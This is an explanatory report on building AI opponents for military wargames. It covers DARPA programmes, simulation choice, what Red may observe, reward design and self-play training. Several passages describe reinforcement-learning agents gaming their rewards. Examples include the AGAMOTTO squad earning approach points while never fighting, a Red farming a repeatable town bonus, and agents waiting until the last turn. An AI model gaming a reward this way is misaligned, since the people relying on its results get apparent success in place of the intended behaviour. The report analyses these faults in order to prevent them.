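The plot also doesn't show how settings interact. The equation predicts that Red will win 70% of the time if the radar and missile ranges both rise by 20%. But if the missile can hit only what the radar detects, the real figure might be 85%, and the designers would have to vary both settings at once to find out. DARPA also asked the teams to measure how tactics, as well as equipment, contribute to balance, and to find metrics beyond wins and losses.

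### What two Gamebreaker teams found

Few results from the programme are public. DARPA promised an update after the first phase, in early 2021, and now lists Gamebreaker as complete but gives no findings. Only two of the nine teams, those of BAE Systems and Purdue University, seem to have published results.

BAE's team included the University of California, Santa Barbara and the company AIMdyn. The team's paper, *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2021), studied a small StarCraft II battle between human marines and aliens called roaches. Gamebreaker's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, was a co-author. The team varied each side's health and attack strength, testing 601 combinations over ten games each. Agents that DeepMind had already trained played every game.

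The team then fitted a Koopman model, which represents a complicated system as a list of measurements and uses a linear equation to predict their next values from the current ones. The list had 202 entries: the strength of each side in each of 100 boxes on the map, and two scores. The fitted model took little computing power to run, so the team could search it for settings at which both sides would lose health at the same rate. They also found from the model that the marines' attack strength mattered far more than the other three settings. StarCraft players already knew this and strengthen their marines' attack early, which is some evidence that the method finds real features of the game.

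In one example, the team cut the marines' attack from 7 to 4.39 and the roaches' from 21 to 17.23. Battles lengthened from about 15 steps to 65, so the two sides were much more evenly matched. But the marines went from winning all ten games to winning only two. By DARPA's definition, this looks like a new imbalance in the roaches' favour. Avila and colleagues argued that StarCraft is deterministic, so the same starting position always gives the same winner, and eight of their ten positions slightly favoured the roaches. They concluded that win rates are a poor measure of balance in such a game.

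This is right about repeated games from one position. A thousand identical games contain no more information than one, and the standard error formula does not apply to them. But it is a less convincing reason to give up win rates, because the team could have drawn several hundred starting positions at random and counted wins across those. Ten positions are too few to show much either way, since a fair coin gives two heads or fewer in ten tosses about 5% of the time.

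Purdue's team worked on MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for AI research. In *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues (2020) had existing programs play one another and trained a neural network to predict the winner at each moment of a game. To see how far they could trust a prediction, they repeated it many times with random parts of the network switched off and checked how much it changed. They then ranked the inputs by their influence on the prediction, using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs.

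For one game, the highest-ranking inputs were the first player's horizontal position and the second player's number of units and health, so the team tried moving the first player's units towards the enemy base and removing health from the enemy. But a network that predicts the winner in mid-game mostly learns who is ahead, and a player can be ahead in a perfectly balanced game. To find an unfair rule, the team had to vary the rules themselves. It came closer in *Toward Automated Game Balance* (DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues, 2021), where it used the same ranking to choose which settings of an unbalanced game to change, then adjusted them until the game was balanced again.

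Both teams' best results therefore restore balance, which is the problem a game company needs to solve. Adapting a balance model to search for imbalance should be mathematically easy, because the search only has to maximise the imbalance it previously minimised. However, a search for the largest imbalance also leads directly to errors in the simulation, and neither team's published work addresses this.

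### Did DARPA want an AI that never fights fair?

In its Gamebreaker solicitation, DARPA asked for a model of balance and said that developing agents to play the games was "not the primary focus of the effort". Teams needed agents mainly to produce enough recorded games to analyse, and BAE and Purdue both used existing players. Many readers probably know Gamebreaker from Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, which has a different emphasis and describes an AI that uses every piece in "the best and most unfair way against its opponents".

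The headline has some basis. DARPA noted that more creative agents would explore more strategies, and it wanted the final reports to cover how well the agents discovered new tactics. Javorsek also hoped to use the methods later to unbalance the wargames that train American forces. But a sponsor should not cite Gamebreaker as proof that someone has built a ruthless Red and shown that it works.

Breaking Defense was writing about the team led by Northrop Grumman, which used Command: Modern Operations, a commercial game that models real ships, aircraft and missiles. The article first describes the game as built on open-source data, meaning facts about weapons that anyone can look up, but then refers twice to its open-source code, meaning software that anyone may read and alter. The article's examples, such as replacing a missile's published speed with a secret one, need only editable data. Northrop's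 partners also included the game's publisher, which could have helped it connect an agent. The claim about the code is therefore doubtful, and a sponsor should check the licence before relying on it. Someone who can edit a missile's speed but can't read the code that determines whether it hits will have trouble finding out why Red keeps winning.

At the start, the publisher's chief executive, Iain McNeil, said in a statement quoted by Defense Daily that he looked forward to seeing whether the AI would find loopholes or strategies "applicable to the real world". Telling the two apart was the main difficulty, and DARPA had not required the teams to do it.

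### COMBAT and the AI brigade

COMBAT (Constructive Machine-learning Battles with Adversary Tactics), which DARPA solicited in late May 2020, came closer to asking for an opponent. DARPA said that the people playing Red in Army wargames relied on long-established tactics and "conventional force employment". It wanted algorithms to command a Red brigade that would adapt to Blue and push Blue to invent new tactics.

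The fullest public account of the requirement is Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers eye embedding artificial intelligence (AI) into war games simulation* (2020). Contractors had to model a motorised rifle brigade, including its company-sized units and chain of command. The brigade's initial behaviours had to follow *The Russian Way of War*, a 2016 Army study of Russian forces and tactics. Red would then evolve in response to Blue's actions. The software also had to produce several feasible courses of action, pick the best and explain its recommendations.

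Starting from a real army's doctrine was a good idea. It makes Red's first move recognisable, and an analyst can trace each later departure from doctrine to the Blue action that prompted it. It also partly answers the objection that an agent rewarded only for winning doesn't learn how a real army fights. But the public description doesn't limit how far Red may depart from that doctrine. After enough rounds of adaptation, the brigade might resemble a Russian one only in its equipment. DARPA could have set a limit by defining "feasible", for instance as a plan that the brigade's fuel, ammunition and radio links could support.

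Each contractor could also use any simulation that could represent the brigade and its companies. Modelling whole companies reduced the effect of terrain on individual units. This makes training simpler, but it leaves out the hedges and ditches that an ambush often depends on. Two contractors could each have delivered an excellent Red whose best tactic failed in the other's simulation, and the requirement provided no way to decide which result to trust.

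DARPA's stated goal for future wargames was a Red that reacts "in ways not easily replicated by human role-players". This is a risky test of quality because a Red could easily pass it by parking a drone on each bridge, which a human player would be embarrassed to try. A safer goal would be moves that human players had not thought of but, after seeing them, agreed a real brigade could carry out.

The requirement to give reasons might have helped here, if the reasons were the real causes of Red's choices. A tank commander who read "the trucks cannot pass under the drone" would see the problem at once, but "this plan has the highest expected return" would not help. DARPA did not specify in its public summary which kind of explanation it would accept.

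It is unknown whether any of this worked. DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described in April 2023 what the programme would deliver if it succeeded. DARPA has since marked COMBAT complete, but the contractors' names and results do not appear to be public. The programme therefore shows what DARPA asked for, but provides no evidence that an AI brigade can be built or that Blue learns from fighting one.

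### SCEPTER and faster simulation

DARPA's next programme, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER), was meant to find plans instead of opponents. Its manager, Aaron Kofford, compared it to the chess engines that help people analyse their games. It was also much larger. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported a $9.9 million contract for Charles River Analytics (*Charles River Analytics to develop machine-generated battle planning*) and an $8.3 million contract for BAE. Parallax Advanced Research, a non-profit, received the third contract.

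DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes exploring scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, so a day of fighting takes about one to nine seconds. The contractors reach these speeds by leaving out detail. According to Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI* (2023), Charles River combines experts' rules of thumb with machine learning, while Parallax has experts draw a battle as a flowchart of events and choices. One Parallax flowchart, drawn by a retired Air Force sergeant, has almost a thousand events.

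BAE runs a detailed military simulation, trains a simpler model on the output and then searches the simpler model. BAE's Gamebreaker team did something similar with StarCraft, and Marco Pravia, the BAE scientist who explained the military method, co-wrote the team's paper. When asked how BAE knows that the details it drops are unimportant, Pravia said that human experts have to judge.

SCEPTER's public description includes a check on this, unlike those of the two earlier programmes. The few best plans go back into a detailed simulation that the military already trusts, and then to human reviewers. This should catch a plan that works only because the fast model left something out, but it cannot recover one that the fast model made impossible. If the simplified map of our river omits a shallow ford, the search will never suggest wading across, so no reviewer will see that plan. The trusted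 simulation may also contain faults, which a second run in the same software will not reveal.

Human review can also screen out plans DARPA wants. A planner may reject a strange plan because it is absurd or merely because nobody taught it at staff college, and DARPA is paying for plans of the second kind. It would help if reviewers named the physical or organisational reason a plan would fail, so that someone could check it. Kofford told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the work was still at the "can this possibly work?" step and that planners would decide whether it was useful. Their verdict does not seem to be public.

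### DISCORD and many strategies at once

The latest programme is DISCORD, or Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses. DARPA published the solicitation on 15 May 2026, with a deadline of 9 July. The programme implements Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up simulation with AI run by the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). According to DARPA's *DISCORD*, the programme aims to build a "tactics engine" that combines live sensor data with detailed simulation and keeps revising its suggestions as the situation changes.

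DARPA wants a portfolio of "genuinely diverse strategies" instead of one optimal plan, because an enemy can prepare for a plan it can predict. In the ridge game, for example, a captain who knows which attack is coming can prepare for it. Having both attacks available doesn't help if the commander nearly always picks the one at the top of the list, because the enemy can still predict the choice.

"Genuinely diverse" also needs a definition before anyone can test for it, because software can produce fifty frontal attacks that differ by only a hundred metres. One workable rule would count two strategies as different only if the enemy's best response to one does badly against the other. On the ridge, the frontal and flank attacks are different under this rule, because each does well against the defence that stops the other. The fifty frontal attacks would count as one strategy if the same defence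 stops them all.

Live data create a problem that the earlier programmes did not have, because an engine that plans from sensors can be misled through them, for example by inflatable tanks. DARPA says that commanders should be able to use their judgement in ways adversaries "cannot poison", but the public text sets no test for this, such as how many false contacts the engine must tolerate. Speed makes the problem worse by leaving less time to check the engine's results. SamSearch's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), a copy of the public notice, promises explainable results that commanders can validate. A staff officer who has four minutes to do that properly, instead of a week, will mostly be deciding whether to trust the machine.

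DISCORD needs a Red, although DARPA does not ask for one, because the engine's rating of a tactic depends on an assumption about how the enemy will respond. A portfolio that beats a foolish enemy in many different ways is still poor. In the notice, DARPA invites proposals that use game theory and a "theory of behavior", but does not specify whose behaviour the model should match or how closely.

DARPA may have set a standard of realism for DISCORD that outsiders cannot read. G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)*, a machine-written summary on a contracting website, mentions a restricted addendum with further technical requirements and evaluation criteria. It also lists human-machine teaming and live experiments as separate areas of work. Another such summary, Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for AI-Driven Tactical Decision Support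 (DISCORD Program)* (2026), adds that teams from IDA and MITRE, two non-profit organisations that advise the government, will take part in evaluation.

DARPA expects to choose several contractors for two twelve-month phases. It does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, so even first-phase results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

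## Choosing the simulation, the opponent's information and its reward

DARPA let each COMBAT contractor choose its own simulation. An agent's tactics depend heavily on that choice, on which reports the designers let it see, and on what they reward. The designers have to decide all three before the first training game, and a mistake usually means retraining from the start.

### Speed, access and trust

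Training takes millions of steps, so the simulation has to be fast, which usually means less detail, as in SCEPTER. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained Red agents in two simulations for a British defence project. They used the Professional Edition of Command, the commercial game used in Northrop Grumman's Gamebreaker work, and RET, a simpler simulation written by their own company. Training ran at 85 steps a second in Command and 735 in RET. The 40 million steps in RET took about 16 hours, including testing, and would have taken more than five days at Command's rate. Detail may explain only part of the difference in speed, because the team ran 128 copies of the environment at once in RET and three in Command.

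RET does not model fuel, fatigue, morale or maintenance. That is tolerable in the one-hour air raid the team simulated, but in a week-long advance Red would learn to drive its tanks without stopping.

A learning program also has to repeatedly read the situation, give an order and see the result, which many simulations do not allow. JCATS, an American military simulation, had a fast batch mode that could not take new orders mid-game. According to Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, developers had to build a new interface before an agent could train at that speed. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) listed what they needed at the US Army Research Laboratory: a programming interface, faster-than-real-time play, many copies running in parallel, random starting conditions, and realistic terrain, visibility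 and weapons. They found no simulation with all of these, so they adapted StarCraft II.

Some simulations are closed for legal reasons. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) notes that distribution restrictions prevent most research teams from using the detailed simulations owned by Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. A ministry may be able to get access for its contractor, but it should make sure that whoever checks the contractor's work has access too.

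The choice of simulation also depends on the officers who will play, because if they lose in one they do not believe in, they will blame the simulation, and they may be right. According to Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021), the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory had used Command since January 2020. Velazquez's *Automation of Wargaming Capabilities* describes Marine organisations working to make Command's units behave more like real marines. Officers who have already argued over a simulation's rules are more likely to take a defeat in it seriously. But they may also have stopped noticing its faults, so their trust does not show that it is accurate.

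Designers can train Red in a fast simulation and move it to a trusted one for play. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained simulated fighter pilots in a purpose-built environment, then had them interact with people in the defence simulation VR-Forces. Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, measured how such a move affects performance. They trained agents in their own fast software, PyReason, then had them play 500 games there, in StarCraft II and in AFSIM, the US Air Force's mission simulation. Teams of five won about 79% of the time in all three. However, the researchers had built the same small grid game in each program, so the test shows that a policy can move between programs but not that its tactics would still work under a different model of combat.

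### Four simulations compared

Atlatl, from the Naval Postgraduate School, is a deliberately simple, turn-based game for trying out learning methods quickly, according to Black and Darken's *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024). They used it again in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025). AFSIM is far more detailed, and RAND, an American research organisation, used it for Zhang, Xu and colleagues' *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020). Command covers any engagement since the Second World War, mostly at the tactical and operational levels, according to *Command*, the product page of its maker, Matrix Pro Sims. Chance's team and *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Military Simulations in Command* (2024) both describe agents trained to play it.

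| Simulation | Scale | Speed | Published use with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Science-fiction battles in real time, with up to hundreds of units | Slower than AFSIM with 5 agents a side, but faster with 20 taking many actions (Mukherji and colleagues) | AlphaStar; a brigade-scale attack (Goecks and colleagues) |
| Atlatl | 10 × 10 hexagons, 6 or 9 units a side, 20 turns each | Fast enough to test each agent over 100,000 games | Learned commanders with scripted units (Black and Darken) |
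| AFSIM | Detailed air missions | Slows down as more agents take more actions | Attacks on air defences (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Command Professional Edition | Land, sea and air, tactical to operational | 85 training steps a second on one cloud machine (Chance and colleagues) | Defence of a coastal area |

The speeds come from different machines and scenarios, so they can't be used to rank the simulations. They also go out of date. Slitherine's *Command war planner general improvements and user interface* mentions a user who used a new feature to cut a nine-hour analysis in Command to three minutes, although the publisher warns that the gain varies greatly.

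Atlatl is the sensible choice for testing, with little effort, whether an idea works at all. StarCraft II suits research on learning methods, but few staff officers will change a war plan because of its results. A Red opponent that will play against those officers should at least finish its training in a simulation such as AFSIM for air operations, or Command if ships and ground forces also matter.

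### What Red may see, and how quickly it may act

Restricting Red to what its own sensors detect takes deliberate work, because it is easier to give a learning program the full state of the simulation. In Atlatl, Black and Darken's learned commanders receive the position and strength of every unit on both sides. A Red trained this way can't be ambushed and never learns to scout, because it already knows where every unit is.

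Chance and colleagues did better in their RET scenario, in which Red's strike aircraft have to stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. Sensors give only the position of a distant unit. At closer range they also give its type, and at the closest range its side and whether it is damaged. Red also has a satellite, whose reports depend on a ground station that Blue is trying to bomb. The trained agent kept its fighters near the approach to that station, because it won more often when the reports continued. If the agent had been given the full state, it would have had no reason to defend the station.

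Hidden information can leak through the list of permitted orders. If the software removes "move north" whenever an unseen truck is in the next square, Red can find the truck by checking which orders are missing. It is better to offer the order and let it fail.

Reports and orders also take time. Suppose that Blue's trucks move one square a turn, a drone's report takes two turns to reach Red's headquarters, and the order to a tank platoon takes one more. By the time the platoon acts, the trucks are three squares from where the drone saw them. The delay forces Red to guess where the trucks are going instead of driving straight to them, and Blue can mislead Red by changing direction. Programmers can create the delay by holding each message in a queue for the right number of turns.

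An agent with delayed orders needs some memory, because the latest report does not show which orders are already on their way. Mukherji and colleagues tested a similar problem with two agents on each side, one of which could act only every second step and took two steps to move. A policy that saw the previous step as well as the current one had a 26% higher win rate.

Red's rate of action needs its own limit. Goecks and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II under restrictions like those on human professionals. The designers should cap the number of orders in any short interval as well as the average, since Red could otherwise save up its orders and issue thirty in the second when the forces meet. Another problem is that StarCraft II units fire automatically at any enemy in view, so they never hesitate or hold fire to stay hidden. Mukherji's team made shooting a separate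 choice in PyReason and gave each agent three bullets.

Perfect coordination is an unfair advantage that is easy to overlook. If one policy moves every Red unit simultaneously using the same shared information, tanks and drones cooperate without radios, and Blue gains nothing by jamming them. Letting each unit act only on its own reports and the messages it receives removes this advantage. In self-play, the copy that plays Blue needs the same restrictions as Red. If it can see everything, Red will learn that hiding and deception never work, and will not try them against human players.

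### Grouping units to limit the number of orders

Suppose Red has twelve platoons, and each can move in one of four directions or fire. Red then has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible combinations of orders each turn. If the platoons are split into groups of three and each group shares one order, there are only 5⁴, or 625.

Black and Darken put three units under each learned manager. The manager picks one of 49 areas on the map, and scripts move the units there and control the fighting. They trained five versions, each for 10 million steps on its own set of scenarios, and tested them against a scripted opponent. The score counts damage, losses and control of towns. The managers averaged 490, and the script playing against itself averaged about −1. An agent that learned to move every unit separately averaged −603. Black and Darken expected this because that method had worked only on boards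 of up to 5 × 5. All the agents were still improving when training stopped, so the comparison shows the benefit of grouping units when training is limited. The benefit also varied between sets of scenarios, and in one set the managers scored only 13.

For larger forces, Black and Darken propose adding a learned commander above the managers. This resembles a real chain of command, but it can be slow to react. In the hybrid version, a manager chooses a new area only after all its surviving units have reached the previous one. If Blue ambushes them halfway, their scripts make them return fire, but the manager can't redirect them. This simplification handicaps Red, and Blue may learn to rely on Red columns continuing into an ambush. A designer could let the manager choose again when its units first make contact.

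### A reward that keeps Red at home

Suppose Red has twenty vehicles outside a town that Blue holds. The designers score +1 for each Blue vehicle destroyed and −1 for each Red vehicle lost. Taking the town would destroy six Blue vehicles and cost Red ten:

6 − 10 = −4

Staying put scores 0, so the agent learns never to attack. Blue's officers might conclude that their defences deter Red, when Red stays put because the designers forgot to give the town any value.

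The obvious repair is a bonus *B* for taking the town, which makes a successful assault worth *B* − 4. Any bonus above 4 gets Red moving, but its size also determines how reckless Red will be. Suppose the assault succeeds with probability *p*, and that a failed one still costs ten vehicles but destroys only three, for a score of −7. The expected score is

p(B − 4) − 7(1 − p) = p(B + 3) − 7

which is positive when *p* is greater than 7/(B + 3). With a bonus of 7, Red attacks only if its chance of success is above 70%. With a bonus of 50, a 14% chance is enough. The designers can ask an intelligence officer what odds the real commander would accept, and work back to the bonus.

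This fix can create a new problem. If the software gives the bonus whenever Red enters the town, Red can capture it once and then get the bonus again each time it drives a vehicle out and back in. At 7 points per trip, ten trips give Red 70 points, probably more than it could get by fighting. Giving the bonus only for holding the town when the game ends prevents this, but Red may then wait until the last turn to rush in, so that Blue has no time to counterattack. Ending each game at a random turn makes that harder to plan.

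Black and Darken had their own last-turn problem, with units moving into the enemy's range just before the end. They added a final bonus of 25 points, which they found discouraged it. Their full reward for a manager is

max(R − P, 0) × (current strength ÷ original strength) + final bonus

*R* is the manager's score from kills, losses and towns. *P* is a penalty of 25 for choosing the same area as another manager. A manager that has earned 100 points, chosen an area no other manager chose and kept 80% of its strength gets 80. Multiplying by the remaining strength encourages Red to preserve its force. But the formula also turns every negative score into zero, so neither the −4 assault on the town nor the loss of all twenty vehicles would score worse than staying put.

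In their RET scenario, Chance and colleagues did not directly penalise Red for its losses. Red earned 1 point for each Blue unit destroyed, its surviving units earned another when all the Blue armour was gone, and every unit received a small penalty for each step it stayed alive. The agent won 91% of its games, against 27% for a plan written by a person. The team warned that a real commander might refuse the risks the agent took. Those risks are not surprising, because an aircraft that was shot down lost only its future points. The plans may still warn Blue about what is possible, as the team suggests, but Blue should know that they were developed without a direct penalty for losing pilots.

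The choice of reward sometimes makes little difference to how often an agent wins. For the coastal scenario in Command, the team trained one agent on objectives, one on curiosity (a reward for reaching situations it could not predict) and one on both. The combined agent won 85% of its games, 14% better than the curiosity agent. The curiosity agent therefore won more than 70% of its games with no reward for winning, which suggests that Blue's fixed plan was easy to beat. Knowing how often an untrained Red wins would help a sponsor judge how much the training added.

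### RAND's air-planning study

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues at RAND wanted a system that could help the US Air Force develop new ways of operating. They needed a simulation because few aircraft had flown real missions against air defences and virtually all of those missions had succeeded, which left little real experience to learn from. They connected open-source learning software to AFSIM and trained agents on highly simplified attacks against surface-to-air missiles.

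The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effect of jammers or decoys on a missile battery. But training was inefficient and sometimes collapsed, so that an agent lost what it had learned. The team thought proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the network, was a step towards solving this. The team expected trained agents to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of aircraft and missiles, but did not know how much computing it would take to train dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile batteries.

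Chance's team has since trained about twenty Red units in less than a day against a similar number of Blue ones, including six missile systems. The team used a much simpler simulation than AFSIM, so RAND's advice to balance speed against accuracy still applies. RAND's warning that a reward can change an agent's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that designers must make sure the reward reflects both risk and intent, also still applies.

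### AGAMOTTO and the squad that would not fight

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype planning tool for leaders of small US Army units. Corbett tried to train a friendly (Blue) squad to destroy an enemy (Red) squad, each with about ten soldiers, around a mock village at the National Training Center. A Red agent would respond to the same reward in the same way.

Corbett used RIDE, a simulation with realistic terrain, at 50 times normal speed on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Results had to arrive within six hours, because a squad leader rarely has longer to plan. The agent knew only its own coordinates and the expected location of its objective. Soldiers in RIDE could not take cover inside buildings or call for artillery. The reward was as follows:

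| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One of its own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

Corbett trained a baseline agent and four variants, changing one setting each time:

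| Version | Average reward | Enemy kills per game | Own losses per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 229 minutes |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 155 minutes |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 | 209 minutes |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 212 minutes |
| No reward or penalty for individual deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 211 minutes |

Every version finished in time, but four of the five killed nobody, including the three with the highest rewards. Without kills, the only positive reward is for moving closer to the enemy. Each decision to move closer earns 0.002, so a reward of 8.66 takes at least 4,330 of them, and a game lasts at most 5,000 steps. The squad evidently spent most of each game approaching an enemy it never fought. It may have been walking a long way or pacing back and forth, since a step forward and a step back together still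 earn 0.0012.

Corbett's explanation is that training settled too early on a mediocre solution in a very large area. The reward probably contributed. A clean victory after 1,000 decisions to approach would earn

1,000 × 0.002 + 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 11.5

while losing the whole squad without killing anyone would earn 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. If those are the only two outcomes, fighting beats a safe 8.66 only when the chance of victory is above 85%. A squad that is still learning to shoot has no such chance. The version without rewards for individual deaths did fight, although one result per version is too little to show that this change was the reason.

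Corbett now proposes to start training from the leader's own plan, but this approach is untested. The reward also needs to change. It could add points for each metre gained and subtract the same number for each metre lost, so that moving back and forth adds nothing to the score. The total reward for approaching could also be far smaller than the reward for winning.

Designers can check for this kind of fault before training by writing out a few plans and scoring them by hand. For AGAMOTTO, the plans might include a clean victory, a costly victory, a defeat and a long walk that never reaches the enemy. If the walk scores nearly as well as a victory, an officer can point out the problem in an afternoon.

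## Training the opponent and testing its strength

After the designers settle Red's reward and what Red may see, they must decide who plays Blue during training. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe such training as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy by trial and error, and the outer loop determines which opponents that policy plays. The inner loop varies little between projects. The outer loop may supply a script, a copy of Red or a population of earlier players, and Red learns to beat the opponents it trains against.

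### Learning against a scripted Blue

A scripted Blue never changes over millions of training steps, so Red has a stable problem to solve and its scores usually climb steadily. Red learns an approximate best response to that one script. If the scripted trucks always go north, Red learns to put everything at the north bridge, and leaving the south bridge open never lowers its score.

Black and Darken trained their hybrid of December 2025, in which learned managers direct scripted units, this way. On average it far outscored both the script and agents that learned to move every unit, but its margin varied a great deal across the five sets of ten random scenarios:

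| Scenario set | Script | Learned units | Hybrid | Hybrid's gain over the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 | 712 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 | 735 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 | 418 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 | 130 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 | 230 |

In the script's column, the script plays both sides, so its score shows which side the scenarios favour. Set 5 gave the hybrid an easy start, which explains over half of its 493 points. Set 4 gave it a hard start, so its 13 points understate how well it played. Scores also depend on how long each side holds the towns. When there is one town, its owner earns 24 points in each of the game's 40 phases, so a side that held it for 20 phases more than its enemy would score 480 if losses were equal. Black and Darken found that the hybrid took towns earlier, held them longer and lost fewer units.

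In testing, each hybrid played against the same script it had trained on, in the same scenarios. The results are good evidence that learned managers can beat this script in these scenarios, but they don't show how the managers would do against a Blue that fights differently. A sponsor should ask for scores against opponents and in scenarios that the developers kept out of training.

Learned agents have also lost to scripts outright. In his 2024 dissertation, Black found that on a fixed training budget learned agents beat the script on boards of up to 6 × 6 hexagons and lost to it on larger ones. He therefore built a hierarchy that would give the lowest level only a small piece of the map. A commander assigned areas to managers, who assigned smaller areas to the units. At each level, software could choose between several behaviours, some scripted and some learned. Black tested combinations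 of these on 20 × 20 boards with 9 to 27 units a side, over 10,000 games each, against the same plain script:

| Commander | Managers | Units | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Plain script | 94 |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | −949 |
| Scripted | Mixed | Mixed | −916 |
| Scripted | Mixed | Plain script | −278 |
| Scripted | Scripted | Plain script | −152 |
| Scripted | Scripted | Learned | −1,699 |

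A "mixed" level could choose among all its behaviours. Replacing the mixed commander with a script gained 33 points, replacing the mixed units gained 638, and replacing the mixed managers gained 126. Most of the loss therefore came from the units, which do the fighting at the bottom of the hierarchy. But even with scripts at every level, the hierarchy did worse than the plain script alone, so dividing up the map also lowered the score. One likely reason is that the commander chose an area only once every 40 phases, or twice in an 80-phase game. Black also notes that he tuned the parts separately and did not retune them after combining them.

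The method of choosing among behaviours had worked better in a smaller test, where Black and Darken reported a 62.6% improvement over the best single behaviour. For each behaviour, a neural network predicts the final score if that behaviour stays in control, and the agent uses the one with the highest prediction. However, each prediction assumes that the enemy will keep following one particular script, so all the predictions become unreliable if a captain changes plan halfway through the game.

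### Self-play and why it can go in circles

Self-play replaces the script with a copy of the current policy, and the algorithm learns from both sides' play. In a wargame where Red has tanks and Blue has trucks, the designers need either two policies that learn together or one policy that takes its side as an input. Either way, Blue improves as Red does, so Red keeps facing an opponent near its own level.

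The trouble is that beating the latest opponent is not the same as getting better. Take a battle between equal forces with three tactics. A rush sends everything at one point, an ambush hides and waits, and a screen spreads out to scout. The ambush destroys the rush, the screen finds the ambush before it is ready, and the rush breaks through the thin screen. Each tactic beats the next 80% of the time:

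| | Against rush | Against ambush | Against screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush wins | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Ambush wins | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Screen wins | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Red's training can go in a circle. For example, the first version might rush, the second learn to ambush, the third learn to screen, and the fourth learn to rush again. Each version would beat the one before it 80% of the time, so a chart of those results would suggest steady progress, even though the fourth version is the same as the first and the third loses to the first 80% of the time.

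Training against a mixture of past opponents breaks the circle. Suppose the pool holds one rush and one ambush, and Red meets each half the time. An ambush now wins 65% of its games, a screen 50% and a rush 35%, so the next version ambushes again. The pool fills up with ambushes. If their share is *a* and the rest are rushes, then

an ambush wins 0.8 − 0.3a

a screen wins 0.2 + 0.6a

The screen becomes the better choice once *a* is above two-thirds. When the pool later has too many screens, the rush comes back. The shares swing less and less and approach one third each. Against that mixture every tactic wins (50 + 80 + 20) ÷ 3 = 50% of the time, so no tactic can exploit it. George Brown proposed this procedure, known as fictitious play, in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it reaches equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

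The proof applies to the pool as a whole, and the newest member may still be a pure ambusher, with an exploitability of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A sponsor who receives only the last agent may therefore not get a balanced Red. The contract should require either the whole pool, with a rule for drawing one member before each game, or a single policy that has learned to randomise.

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which two players grow armies on a grid, see only the squares near their own and try to capture each other's general. The agent first learned to imitate 16,320 games between people. Self-play then improved it, but also made it gather an army and attack almost all the time, which experienced players could fend off. Adding a reward for land, troops and castles produced an agent that beat the attacking one in 71.9%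 of games. Finally, they trained the agent against a pool of its three most recent versions, replacing the oldest whenever a new version did well enough. This agent beat the previous one in 70.2% of games and reached the top 25 among human players.

### Exploiters and response oracles

A pool of Red's past versions contains only mistakes that Red has already learned to punish. DeepMind's AlphaStar added opponents trained to find new mistakes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the system, which used a league with three kinds of player.

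The main agents had to be good against everyone. They played partly against themselves and partly against past members of the league, and they most often met the opponents that were hardest to beat. One of the rules made the chance of meeting an opponent proportional to (1 − x)², where *x* is the agent's win rate against it. If an agent beats three old opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. It then plays 71% of these games against the opponent it beats least often and about 1% against the one it beats most often.

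The main exploiters played only against the main agents, and their only goal was to beat them. An exploiter could use a crude early attack that any other opponent would have stopped, as long as the current main agent did not stop it. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point to look for another weakness. The main agents then had to practise against the frozen copy until its strategy stopped working. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

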